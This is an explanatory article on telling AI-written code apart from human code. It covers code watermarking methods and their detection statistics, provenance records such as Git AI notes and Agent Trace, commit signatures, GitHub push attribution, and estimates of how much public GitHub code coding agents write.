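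Contributors protested on only 4.1% of these pull requests, but this is weak evidence that most of the accusations were fair, because a newcomer whose work a maintainer closed within hours, as was typical, may leave without protesting. Some of those who did protest wanted the pull request reopened or objected to the decision, without denying that they had used AI. Raskin and colleagues had no independent record of how anyone had written the code, so they could not check the maintainers' judgements. A proper test on concealed work would need such a record, made while the code was being written.

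## Can generated code carry a hidden watermark?

Detectors depend on agents' incidental habits, which can change. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider deliberately adds by influencing which tokens the model produces. The pattern is part of the code itself, so it remains when a developer turns off commit trailers or a maintainer squash-merges a pull request. Someone with the key can test for it.

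Anthropic now applies a hidden watermark to the text produced by Claude Code, a major coding agent. But *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the published method behind this watermark on two models whose weights anyone can download, and found that detection on code was close to chance. Code usually leaves a model too few free choices for a watermark to form a strong pattern.

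### The green-list scheme

Many watermarks for generated text build on a scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The watermark changes the scores just before the draw:

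1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token, or several of them, to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green part and a red part. A setting, γ, determines the fraction that is green.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, then makes a new split for the token after that.

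The split depends on the preceding tokens, so the scheme doesn't favour the same words everywhere. A checker with the key can recreate each split from the text and count the green tokens, without running the model. Text written without the key should contain green tokens at about the rate γ, while text from a watermarked model contains more.

If *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* the number of tokens and γ the expected green fraction, the test statistic is

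*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance alone. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as watermarked if *z* is above 4, which should wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000. That is far lower than the false-alarm rates of the detectors described earlier.

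The scheme works well on ordinary prose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested it on 200-token passages that continued news-like text, with γ set to 0.5. They detected the watermark in 98.4% of the passages, which contained an average of 159.5 green tokens.

### How much code the test needs

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 65% of the tokens in a piece of marked code are green. If the code has 200 tokens, 130 are green, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2 and the code passes the threshold.

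A 20-token edit with the same green fraction has 13 green tokens, compared with the ten expected by chance, which gives a *z* of only about 1.3. Around 13% of unmarked edits of that length would have at least 13 green tokens by chance, so the test can't determine where the edit came from. Even if all ten or so tokens in Ana's playlist fix were green, *z* would be about 3.2, still below the threshold.

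Because *z* grows with the square root of the length, a weaker watermark takes far more text to detect. The test needs about 178 tokens to reach a *z* of 4 if 65% of them are green, and 1,600 if 55% are.

A checker could also combine several edits by one contributor. Nine 20-token edits at 65% green would together give a *z* of about 4.0. That would be good evidence that a watermarked model wrote some of the contributor's code, but it wouldn't show which edits it wrote.

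### Why code is hard to mark

The strength of the mark depends on entropy, which measures how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over the possible next tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a simple loop:

```
for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]
```

After the first few tokens, the rest are nearly fixed, so a watermark could change few of them without causing harm.

In the simplest version of the scheme, the software never produces a red token, which would break a program whenever a required bracket happened to be red. The usual version only raises the scores of green tokens, which is safer but can still cause errors. Suppose the required token has a probability of 0.999 and is red, and a wrong token with a probability of 0.001 is green. With δ set to 2, a value the researchers tested, the wrong token's probability rises to about 0.007, which makes an error seven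 times as likely while adding almost nothing to the watermark.

If the model instead chooses between two equally suitable variable names, one green and one red, the same setting makes it pick the green one 88% of the time. Nearly all the useful signal comes from choices like this, and code has fewer of them than prose. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) still describes the trade-off between detectability and code quality as a key challenge.

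Human code that repeats a green sequence of tokens many times could also wrongly appear marked, because a repeated sequence always gets the same colours. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each sequence only once. This prevents the false alarm but leaves less evidence for detecting a watermark in repetitive code.

### Marking only the free choices

*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) proposes SWEET, a method that does not watermark predictable tokens. It favours green tokens only at positions where the entropy is above a threshold, and the checker skips the same low-entropy positions.

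Skipping predictable tokens makes the watermark easier to detect. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, of which 150 are predictable and 50 are free choices. Half of the predictable tokens are green by chance, while the watermark raises the number of green tokens among the free choices to 40. Counting everything gives 115 green tokens and a *z* of 2.1. Counting only the free choices gives a *z* of 4.2, because the 150 uninformative tokens no longer add noise.

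The checker in a later method, EWD, weights each token according to its entropy instead of using a sharp cut-off, so tokens with many plausible alternatives count most.

Both methods make checking harder because the checker has to run a language model on the code to find the entropy at each position. SWEET's procedure also uses the original prompt, which a repository rarely contains.

*CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark that can be checked without running the model. The method uses existing text to list tokens that a wide range of other tokens can follow. The software marks only the positions after these cue tokens, and the checker looks only there. The list has to stay secret.

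They compared the methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows the share of watermarked samples that each method detected, first with any English text included and then with the code alone.

| Method | With English text | Code alone | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | – | 53.1% |
| Original green-list scheme | 24.4% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
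| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% | 54.9% |
| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% | 54.9% |
| Code Acrostic | 85.4% | 34.8% | 51.2% |

The watermarks did little harm to correctness here. Code Acrostic solved about three fewer of the 164 problems than the unmarked model, and the other methods solved two or three more, which may well be luck.

Most of the detectable mark was in the English text. Lin and colleagues describe this text as comments, but their example also has a chatbot-style paragraph after the function that explains how it works. Such a paragraph would not normally reach a repository. On code alone, even the best method missed about two in three samples, and these results are a better guide for a project whose code has few comments. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often the same threshold would flag unmarked code, so the detection rates may look better than they are.

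### Rewriting finished code

Other watermarking methods rewrite parts of the finished code without changing what it does. For example, they can turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop or replace `2 * x` with `x + x`. Each choice between two equivalent versions can record one bit, a 0 or a 1.

*CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) hides a four-bit message in a program by changing its names, loops, mathematical expressions and organisation. Each kind of change carries one bit. A language model makes a suitable change of that kind to encode a 1 and makes none to encode a 0. To read the message, the checker searches a private collection of original programs for the closest match, and a language model then identifies the changes between the two versions.

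The checker therefore needs a copy of the unmarked original. An agent's vendor would have to store the code it generated for every customer, including private code. The vendor might then be able to match code directly against this archive and would have less need for a watermark.

RoCoMark, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), can read its watermark without the original code. One neural network chooses changes to the code's syntax and variable names, and another reads four bits from the result. The researchers trained the system against language models that rewrote the marked code, so that it would learn to use features that often survive rewriting.

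Because these methods start from working code, they can test each change and rarely break anything. In both studies, over 99% of programs passed the relevant checks after marking. Zhang and colleagues found that SWEET, which acts during generation, produced fewer working programs, especially on harder problems.

But a change that passes a test can still be unacceptable in a real project. In one of RoCoMark's examples, the variable `arr` became `ENDPOINTS` and `i` became `I`. The function still worked, but a reviewer would probably object to the names. CLASP's rules include renaming functions and swapping the order of their parameters, which could break other files that call them. They also include changing `a && b` to `b && a`, which can cause a crash if `a` checks that `b` is safe to evaluate. For example, a program might check that a playlist isn't empty before reading its first track.

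### Naming the tool or the session

The green-list scheme tests only whether code was marked with one particular key. A mark that carries several bits could also identify the tool, the model's version or the session that produced the code. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) argues that if generated code turns out to have a security flaw, knowing which model release wrote it would help people notify the provider and find other affected projects.

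*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) embeds an eight-bit message in code during generation. It divides the message into two-bit blocks, and each position in the code carries part of one block. Earlier methods chose each position's block from the exact tokens just before it, so renaming a variable could mix up the blocks. SynMark instead uses a small neural network trained to assign the same block to equivalent versions of the code. It also limits how strongly the watermark influences token choice where a different token could break the syntax.

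The table compares SynMark with the two methods that rewrite finished code. Bit accuracy is the share of bits the checker reads correctly, and random guessing would average 50%. The studies used different models and programs, so small differences between columns mean little.

| | CLASP | RoCoMark | SynMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 4 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| Bit accuracy, unedited code | 98–99.7% | 97% | 80–89% |
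| Bit accuracy, all variables renamed | 82–93% | Not tested | 82–84% on two models |
| Bit accuracy after a language model rewrote the code | 77–83% | 75% on average | Not tested |
| Effect on correctness | Over 99% still passed | Over 99.7% still passed | 2 to 8 percentage points fewer problems solved |

Zhang and colleagues tested the RoCoMark watermark by renaming up to half of the variables. Its ROC AUC for distinguishing marked from unmarked code fell from about 0.97 to 0.90. When language models rewrote the code, the ROC AUC averaged 0.74.

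SynMark withstands added comments better than changes in structure. On the smallest of its three models, adding comments lowered bit accuracy only from 80.3% to 79.6%, while restructuring the code lowered it to 64.2%. The restructuring used the same types of edits as the training did, so unfamiliar edits might lower accuracy further.

Even when bit accuracy is high, the chance of reading the whole message correctly can be low. If errors are independent, SynMark's accuracy on unedited code implies that the checker would read all eight bits correctly only about 17% to 38% of the time. Eight bits can distinguish 256 tools or model versions, but numbering a million sessions would take 20 bits. Extra bits could also help correct errors, but a longer message would need more code to carry it.

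SynMark's checker also assumes that the code has a mark. It would read eight bits from a human-written function too, so a project would first need another way to tell whether a marked model was involved.

RoCoMark tests for a mark by checking whether all four bits match the expected message, but one unmarked program in 16 would match by chance. In a test on code that one language model had rewritten, RoCoMark detected 46% of the marked samples and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the unmarked ones. At those rates, if 5.9% of samples were marked, which was the agent share of the commits Horikawa and colleagues studied, fewer than two in five flagged samples would actually be marked.

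### Which coding agents watermark their code?

Code written by Claude Code carries a hidden watermark, at least in principle. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Code among the products whose text is watermarked, and in November 2026 the marked models included Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic began with models released from 2 August 2026 and later added many older ones. Code that those older models produced before they were added has no watermark.

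It is less clear whether other agents, such as Google's Jules and OpenAI's Codex, watermark the code they write. Google has used a text watermark in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to Nemecek and colleagues, and OpenAI describes text watermarking as a measure for ChatGPT users in the EU. Neither fact establishes that the companies' coding agents do the same. The companies may have little legal reason to mark code, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the duty to mark AI output.

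Anthropic and Google both use versions of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them to choose the next token. In each round, the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate determine a value of 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher value wins. A checker recalculates these values for the finished text. They average one half in unmarked text and more in marked text.

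In code, all the candidates may be the same closing bracket. The bracket is then chosen whatever the values are, so the program still works but the choice adds no watermark. This is consistent with Nemecek and colleagues' finding that detection on code was close to chance. In the same tests, the watermark lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other.

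Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that code generally has less watermarking than other text, that comments can carry the mark, and that the effect on the code itself is negligible. Anthropic hasn't published detection rates for Claude Code. Claude Code's commit messages and pull request descriptions are also generated text, so they should carry the mark, but many are too short to test reliably on their own.

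An outside audit supports Anthropic's statement that the watermark exists, but doesn't show that it works on code. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, repeatedly asked Claude models to write a long number and then choose one of four fruits. If the text is watermarked, the number just before the fruit should shift the choice in a consistent way. In September 2026, changing the number's last digit shifted the choice strongly on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as watermarked, and much less on two models that Anthropic did not list as watermarked.

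The planned test was nevertheless inconclusive, because Fable refused some versions of the request more often than others. An unmarked model from another company also showed a shift of about the same size. Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic listed the other two models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as marked. With the same prompts as before, Sonnet 5 now showed a shift that closely matched Fable's, but Haiku 4.5 still showed none. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

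### Who can check

The company that holds the key decides who can test for the mark. If it published the key, anyone could run the test, but they could also forge the mark or check whether their edits had removed it. Anthropic keeps its key secret and runs the detector itself. In November 2026, the detector was in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers and educational organisations, and for companies with a legal need to check their own Claude output. The maintainer of a small open-source project isn't obviously in any of these groups.

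Outsiders also have to take the result on trust because, according to Nemecek and colleagues, no company has published the threshold its detector uses or how often it flags human text. They also point out that a vendor could give each customer a different key and then identify the customer by which key matches. Anthropic says that its mark can't be traced to a person or organisation, but no outside test can confirm how it assigns its keys. If that is true, a maintainer could learn from the mark that Claude was involved but not who had used it.

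Every vendor has its own key and possibly its own method. To check one commit, a maintainer might have to send it to several companies, each with its own rules for access. A negative result from Anthropic would not show whether a Google or OpenAI model had written the code. Each additional test would also raise the chance of a false alarm.

The mark identifies a model's provider, which may not be the company that made the agent. Anthropic applies its mark wherever people use a supported Claude model, including through its API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. If Ana used another company's agent with a supported Claude model, her code would carry Claude's mark. A company that makes an agent but doesn't run the model could try to add its own mark through instructions in the prompt. *PromptMark* (2026) takes this approach and looks for the mark in the first letters of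 names and comments.

Open-weight models are a larger gap. The software that draws each token usually adds the watermark, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer can use a version of that software that doesn't. Developers can instead train the model itself to produce the watermark's pattern, but anyone with the weights can train it further, which might weaken the pattern.

### Files that people and agents share

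Most files in an established project contain work by many people. If an agent adds a 200-token function, 65% of it green, to a file with 1,800 unmarked tokens, the function alone has a *z* of 4.2, but the whole file has a *z* of 1.3, the same as the 20-token edit. A checker should therefore test only the lines that a commit adds, which Git can supply, and use the older lines around them to work out the first few splits.

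Even the added lines may contain little that the agent chose. Agents often repeat existing code when they move or replace part of a file, and they reuse names that other people picked. These repeated tokens are highly predictable, so they carry almost no watermark. For the same reason, Anthropic warns that its watermark may be undetectable when Claude only corrects the grammar of someone else's text.

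The prompt may also affect how much of the code is marked. SynthID-Text normally leaves a token unmarked if the same short run of tokens has already come before it. Desyatirikov showed on a small model that the software can also include the prompt in this check, so text copied from the prompt gets no mark. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether its version does this. If it does, much of a coding agent's output could go unmarked, because the prompt usually contains much of the file the agent is editing.

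Formatters can then weaken any remaining mark. Spaces and line breaks are tokens or parts of tokens, so changing the layout can alter both the tokens the checker counts and the ones it uses to recreate each split. Renaming a variable has the same two effects everywhere the name appears. A developer may make either change without trying to hide anything. The mark can survive if enough of the original text remains, but a few changes may be enough to make it undetectable in a short function.

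A watermark can also appear in code that a person largely designed. If Ana wrote a long program in Python and asked Claude Code to translate it into Rust, the model would choose most of the new tokens, so the translation could test positive. That result would correctly indicate that Claude had processed the code, but it couldn't show that Ana designed the program. Showing that would require a record of the work kept outside the code.

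## Can authorship be recorded while the code is being written?

The software that runs an agent can save each exact change as the agent makes it, so nobody has to guess later from the style of the code. The resulting provenance record shows which tool, model or person produced which lines. Unlike a trailer in the commit message, it can separate an agent's lines from a person's within one commit. But whoever runs the agent usually controls the recording too, and can leave it off.

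### How Git AI records each line

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, makes such records for many agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot. It relies on hooks, which are commands that an agent's software runs automatically before or after each tool call. Suppose Claude Code adds a check for an empty playlist, and Ana then types a message for the user between its two lines:

```
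40   def play_next(playlist):
41 +     if not playlist:
42 +         show_message("Nothing to play")
43 +         return
44       track = playlist[0]
```

Git AI would record this in four steps:

1. After Claude Code's edit, a hook runs the command `git ai checkpoint`. It compares the files with their state at the previous checkpoint and saves the difference as the agent's work.
2. Ana adds line 42. Git AI saves changes made between agent runs as a person's work.
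3. The checkpoints stay in `.git/ai`, a folder inside Ana's copy of the repository, until Ana commits.
4. Git AI then combines them into one log and attaches it to the new commit as a Git note.

The main part of the note would look roughly like this:

```
player.py
    session_1 41,43
```

The note also records the agent, the model, the person who ran the session and a link to the full conversation. The commit message stays as Ana wrote it. The method also works when Ana runs the commit command herself, in which case Claude Code can't add a trailer.

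### Keeping the notes attached

Git files each note under the identifier of its commit. Rebases and squash merges create new commits with new identifiers, so an ordinary note would stay attached to the old commit. Git AI runs in the background, detects these operations and writes new notes, typically within a tenth of a second. After a rebase, it copies the attributions that apply to the final changes. After a squash merge, it combines the notes of the original commits. In the earlier example, where a squash merge erased Claude's trailers, a combined note would still distinguish Claude's lines from Ana's test.

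When a maintainer presses the merge button on GitHub, the merge runs on GitHub's servers, where Git AI isn't installed. A team using Git AI therefore needs automated workflows in its repositories as well as the extension on every machine. Git AI's documentation also lists some operations it doesn't fully handle, such as renaming a file with `git mv`.

Notes are also easy to lose because they sit in a separate part of the repository, `refs/notes/ai`, which Git doesn't upload or download by default. Git AI transfers them with each push and fetch, but someone who copies the repository without the extension gets only the code and commit messages and has to request the notes separately. A researcher who downloaded thousands of repositories in the usual way would miss even the public notes. If Ana never shares her notes, the only copy is on her computer, and everyone else has an unmarked commit.

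Outside contributors usually work in a fork, their own copy of the project on GitHub. Notes that Ana pushes to her fork don't become part of her pull request. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, the tool can now carry them over during the merge, but only if the project has set up the workflow.

In repositories with around 1,000 commits an hour, developers' uploads of notes conflicted and some notes were lost. In response, Git AI's makers added an optional server that stores the notes outside the repository. With that option on, a push no longer updates `refs/notes/ai`, so outsiders may have no notes to fetch.

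### How accurate are the records?

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Git AI's accuracy. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* addresses accuracy by explaining that agents report their own lines, but it gives no error rate. Self-reporting avoids a detector's guesswork, but the records can still be wrong.

Git AI's changelog lists several failures. Copilot's command-line tool, Codex's desktop app and Cursor each changed how they named or reported their edits, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI's makers adapted. Since Git AI treats changes between agent runs as human, it may have credited some of those lines to developers. In other cases it counted lines between two agent edits as human, or lost or misassigned notes after squash merges and pull requests from forks. The makers now run random sequences of rebases, merges and similar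 operations to check that attribution carries over correctly, but these tests can't show whether the first checkpoint was right.

Some results depend on what counts as an agent's work. If an agent runs an ordinary program that generates a database file, Git AI credits the file to the agent, although the model only chose the command. Code that Ana pasted from a chatbot in her browser would probably count as hers, because no hook would run. When a cloud agent commits without a note, Git AI falls back on known email addresses and account names, which researchers already search for. Most of these errors would understate the agent's share of the work.

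### Shared formats

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for authorship records, so that one tool can read records made by another. Each record lists files and ranges of lines, and can give the model, a link to the conversation and one of four labels: human, AI, mixed or unknown. To find who wrote line 43 of Ana's file, a reader would use Git's `blame` command to identify the commit that last changed it, look up the record for that commit, and find the range that contains the line.

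The specification doesn't define where to store the records or what to do with them after a rebase or merge. It does let a record include a hash, a short fingerprint of a range of lines, so that a tool can recognise the code after it moves. But changing a single character normally changes the hash, so running a formatter could break the link. The same "mixed" label covers both an agent's function in which Ana corrected a typo and one that she almost entirely rewrote. The specification also sets no standard of accuracy, so a tool could follow the format and still attribute every line to the wrong author.

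Adoption of Agent Trace seems to be at an early stage. The consultancy Thoughtworks placed the format in its "Assess" category in April 2026 and reported early interest from teams (*Agent Trace*, 2026). Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* notes that the project's introductory file names Google's Jules and Cognition, the maker of Devin.

Tools that use Git notes don't yet store them in a standard place. *agent-trace CLI*, which implements Cursor's format, uses `refs/notes/agent-trace`. Git AI uses `refs/notes/ai`, and *Documenting AI-generated code commits* proposes the same location for notes with entirely different contents. A project that adopted both Git AI and the paper's proposal could end up with notes that one of its tools can't read.

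### Links to the session

Line records show where an agent worked, and a session log can add what the developer asked for and what the agent did in response. In *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, Birkholz and Heldt (2026) propose a format that would hold both, with the session's messages, tool calls and reasoning stored alongside file attribution.

For now, most readers have at best a link to the log, such as those that Claude Code and Copilot's cloud agent put in commits. Anyone who can read the commit can see the link, but the vendor's access rules and the user's settings determine who can open the log.

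Git AI's links have similar limits. For a developer working alone, Git AI keeps the conversations on that developer's computer, so the link in the note is no use to anyone else. Its team version uses a shared store with access controls, and only the person who created a session can read the raw conversation. In either case, a maintainer judging a stranger's pull request would probably have no access.

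### What a signature adds

A cryptographic signature covers the whole commit, including the snapshot of the files and the message. Once Ana has signed a commit that includes Claude's trailer, nobody can remove the trailer or alter the code without invalidating the signature. The signature doesn't protect Git notes, which Git stores outside the commit.

The open-source tool *agentdiff* deals with this by signing the attribution records themselves. Each record gives the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the line ranges, and a reader can verify that nobody has changed it since it was signed. But if the key is on Ana's computer, she could edit the record before signing it.

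Ana could give her agent its own signing key to help readers tell its commits from hers. GitHub (2022) began to accept signatures made with SSH keys, which many developers already use to log in, and set no limit on how many signing keys an account can have. But GitHub would label commits signed with either key "Verified", and readers would have to rely on Ana to tell them which key was the agent's.

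### GitHub's record of who pushed a commit

In October 2026 GitHub began storing, with each commit, the logged-in account that pushed (uploaded) it (GitHub, *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview*, 2026). This record doesn't depend on the contributor's computer. GitHub already checked the account at every push, but it now keeps the result on the commit's page, next to the author and committer fields, which GitHub calls "just strings". Only GitHub Enterprise customers can join the preview, so most open-source projects can't use it yet.

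Listing who pushed each commit is mainly meant to stop an attacker who controls a minor account from passing off commits as a trusted maintainer's. It would also expose some forged agent marks. If Ana typed `devin-ai-integration[bot]` into the author field, GitHub would still list Ana as the pusher. An optional rule rejects a push if the committer's address isn't one of the pusher's verified addresses. The rule doesn't check the author field, so Ana could still name Devin there as long as she left herself as the committer.

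Push attribution identifies the account that pushed the code, but it can't show whether a person or an agent wrote it. If Ana runs Claude Code on her machine, it would normally push with her login, so GitHub would list her whether she wrote every line or none. The record is more informative when an agent has its own account, as Devin does.

An employer may be able to find out more than the public can. Since September 2026, enterprise owners have been able to export a list of every key and access token that can reach their repositories and match it with the activity log (GitHub (2026)). The public can't see that list. If Ana's agent had its own token, her company could separate the agent's activity from hers.

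### One commit, four records

Suppose Ana's three-line fix has all the records described above: Claude's trailer, a Git AI note, Ana's signature and a log that the agent's vendor keeps. The table covers each one separately.

| Record | What it shows | Who could alter or fake it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer, without a signature | That a person or program put Claude's name in the message | Ana, or anyone who rewrites the commit before others have it | Anyone can read it, but nobody can confirm it from the commit alone |
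| Git note | That Git AI attributed lines 41 and 43 to Claude's session | Ana, or anyone allowed to push notes; the commit's identifier stays the same | Anyone who can fetch the notes |
| Signed commit | That Ana's key approved exactly this code and this message | Nobody can alter it unnoticed, but anyone with the key, including an agent, can sign something false | Anyone with Ana's public key |
| Vendor's session log | What the model received and what it produced | The vendor | The vendor, and whoever has permission to open the log |

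The first three all come from Ana's computer. She could delete the trailer, edit the note to remove the credit to Claude, and then sign the commit. The records would look normal and the signature would be valid, so a reader would wrongly conclude that Ana had written all three lines. Signing the commit makes it harder for others to change Ana's account of the work, but it doesn't make that account more likely to be true.

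The vendor's log is the only one of the four that Ana doesn't control. It would contain the edit that produced lines 41 and 43, and a reader could compare that edit with the commit. It might not show who typed line 42, because Ana could have added it after the session ended. Without the trailer and the link, a maintainer wouldn't know that the log exists or which vendor to ask for it.

### What recording costs

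Session logs can contain passwords, customer data or remarks that a developer never meant to publish. Git AI keeps conversations out of the repository for this reason, and its team store filters out secrets and personal information. By contrast, *agentdiff* puts an excerpt of the prompt in the repository, and *Documenting AI-generated code commits* proposes including the full series of prompts. Readers of a public project would learn much more from those records, but a prompt is very hard to remove once it has been published in a commit message.

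Records of who wrote each line can also show managers how people work. Git AI sells a version that calculates the AI share of each pull request, team and repository, and connects spending on agents with the resulting code. A company can import its org chart, and team leads can see their team's usage and live activity, while other engineers see only their own figures. Developers who expect a manager to judge them by these numbers have a reason to turn the recording off, or to paste code in by hand so that it counts as theirs, and either would make the records less accurate.

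Recording authorship this way also depends on the companies that sell the agents. According to a banner on its website, Git AI is now part of OpenAI. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), a September entry in a news digest, says OpenAI hired the founders to help show what Codex is worth to its customers. In November OpenAI announced that it would also buy Pierre, which runs a code storage service. OpenAI now owns a tool that people use to compare its agent with rivals, which is a conflict of interest even if the tool treats all agents alike. The extension's code is open, so outsiders can check it for bias and could maintain it themselves. They couldn't do the same for session logs on a vendor's servers, and if the vendor deletes those logs, the links to them in old commits stop working.

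### Where recording can be enforced

An open-source maintainer can't install Git AI on contributors' computers the way an employer can install it on every company computer. A missing note is therefore no better evidence that a human wrote the code than a missing trailer is. Requiring notes wouldn't solve the problem, because Git accepts any text as a note and a contributor could write one by hand.

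Without the contributor's help, a platform can record only what passes through its own systems. GitHub handles every push to its site, so it can always store the account that made it. It also runs Copilot's cloud agent, so it can log the agent's sessions and credit the agent in its commits. If a contributor copied that agent's code into a file on their own machine and pushed it as their own work, GitHub's record of the new commit would contain only the contributor's account.

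## How much public code do agents write?

Nobody keeps a complete public record of which commits agents wrote, so most estimates count attribution marks. In March 2026, about 5% of new public commits on GitHub had a mark from an AI coding tool. In late November, about 18% of a sample of new public pull requests had one. Both figures are minimums because they miss unmarked work. Other estimates range from under 1% to over 70%, mainly because they count different units in different sets of projects.

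### The estimates side by side

The best-known figures cover only Claude Code. Paul Kinlan compared its marked commits with all public commits on GitHub in two separate weeks about six months apart, and Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) reproduces the results. In February 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at 4% and forecast that it would pass 20% of daily commits by the end of the year, according to Techmeme's *Claude Code currently authors 4% of all public GitHub commits*.

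Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports how many recent public pull requests have any agent's mark, using the company's index of coding agents, which is updated daily. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), an annual report on activity across the site, gives a higher figure. More than 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026).

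Other studies count whole projects. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) counts a project as an adopter if it has agent files, a marked commit or an agent's pull request. Their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), applies the same rules to projects created after August 2025. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) looks only for `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in the main folder of popular repositories.

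| Agent work | Out of | Date | Signals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code commits | All public commits on GitHub | Late September 2025; mid-March 2026 | Marks | 0.7%; 4.5% |
| Commits | 15 large projects | First half of 2026 | Agent as author or co-author | Under 1% |
| Commits | 5,682 repositories behind widely used packages | August 2025; July 2026 | Four kinds of mark | 0.48%; 5.32% |
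| Commits | 1,226 established repositories (Horikawa and colleagues) | June 2025 to August 2026 | Marks, except Codex's | 5.9% |
| Pull requests | The 1,990 most recent public ones | Late November 2026 | Marks | 17.8% |
| Pull requests | Public ones in 32 programming languages | October 2026 | Marks | 30.1% |
| Pull requests | GitHub's own total | September 2026 | Began with an agent's draft | Over 40% |
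| Projects | 22,854 popular, active repositories | October 2026 | Instruction files | 26.3% |
| Projects | About 128,000 established projects | End of May 2026 | Files, commits and pull requests | 31.6–38.2% |
| Projects | 12,794 new projects | April 2026 | Files, commits and pull requests | 71.8–76.2% |

### Commits, pull requests or projects

Ana's squashed pull request shows how much the result depends on what is counted. Claude Code made two of its three commits, and the maintainer combined all three into one that kept only the title. Counting pull requests would credit an agent with one out of one, counting the original commits would give two out of three, and counting commits on the project's main branch would give none out of one. In a count of projects that use agents, this pull request would put the whole project in the same category as one that agents had written almost entirely.

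Agents also divide up their work differently. Amplifying has counted about 45 marked commits for every marked pull request from Claude Code, but only 2.2 for Copilot. Many of Claude Code's commits probably never go through a pull request, so the ratio doesn't measure the size of its pull requests. Replit's agent saves a commit for each prompt and never opens a pull request, while Amplifying can count Codex's work only in pull requests. Amplifying adds commits and pull requests together as "units", so Claude Code's 83% of the 225.8 million total is not its market share.

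None of these units measures how much code agents write. Robbes and colleagues found that in established projects, the median AI-assisted commit added 30 lines, compared with 10 for the median commit they classed as human. Agents' share of new lines is therefore probably higher than their share of commits.

### Which projects researchers choose

The analyst firm RedMonk found declared agents on under 1% of commits in 15 large projects in the first half of 2026. It chose projects with many contributors and favoured ones written in C. With RedMonk's two signals and merge commits left out, the share is 0.54% in those 15 projects and 3.57% in the repositories behind widely used packages. Searching for two more kinds of signal raises the shares only to 1.05% and 4.13%, so the choice of projects affects these figures far more than the choice of signals.

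The use of instruction files varies between projects in a similar way. Zarzycki found them in 40.8% of popular TypeScript repositories but 13.0% of those in C, which fits RedMonk's low result. They were in 59.6% of the 89 repositories with the most stars, compared with 23.2% of the least-starred group.

Marked commits were concentrated in a small share of repositories. Of the 3,533 package repositories with any commits in the year to July 2026, 687 had a marked commit, and ten accounted for 40.8% of all marked commits. An average share of 5% can therefore reflect heavy agent use in a few projects and no sign of agents in most. Growth had also slowed, with the monthly share in these repositories staying between about 4.6% and 5.3% from April to July.

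A project's age makes an even larger difference. In early April 2026, Robbes and colleagues found agent traces in 71.8% of new projects and 26.5% of established ones. Among projects with traces, the median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30% in the new projects and 10% in the established ones. But the sample included new projects only if they already had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may therefore contain too many projects that use agents, since agents make it easier to reach those thresholds within a few months.

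Repeated measurements of the same projects are better evidence of growth than comparisons between studies. Robbes and colleagues measured nearly the same set of established projects three times and estimated agent adoption at 22.2% or more in February 2026, 26.5% in April and 31.6% at the end of May. However, a project still counts if its only agent commit is an old one, so the total can keep rising even if some projects have stopped using agents.

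The upper ends of these ranges include an estimate of hidden use. Among new projects with agent files, including those with files that Git ignores, 73.2% also had a detectable agent commit. Robbes and colleagues assume that adopters without such files leave detectable commits at the same rate. The 1,510 projects they found with agent commits but no files would then represent about 2,062 adopters (1,510 / 0.732). Adding these to the 7,680 projects with files gives 9,742, or 76.2% of the sample. If developers who hide agent files are also more likely to turn off the marks that identify agent commits, even the upper estimate is too low.

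### Marks in commits and marks on pull requests

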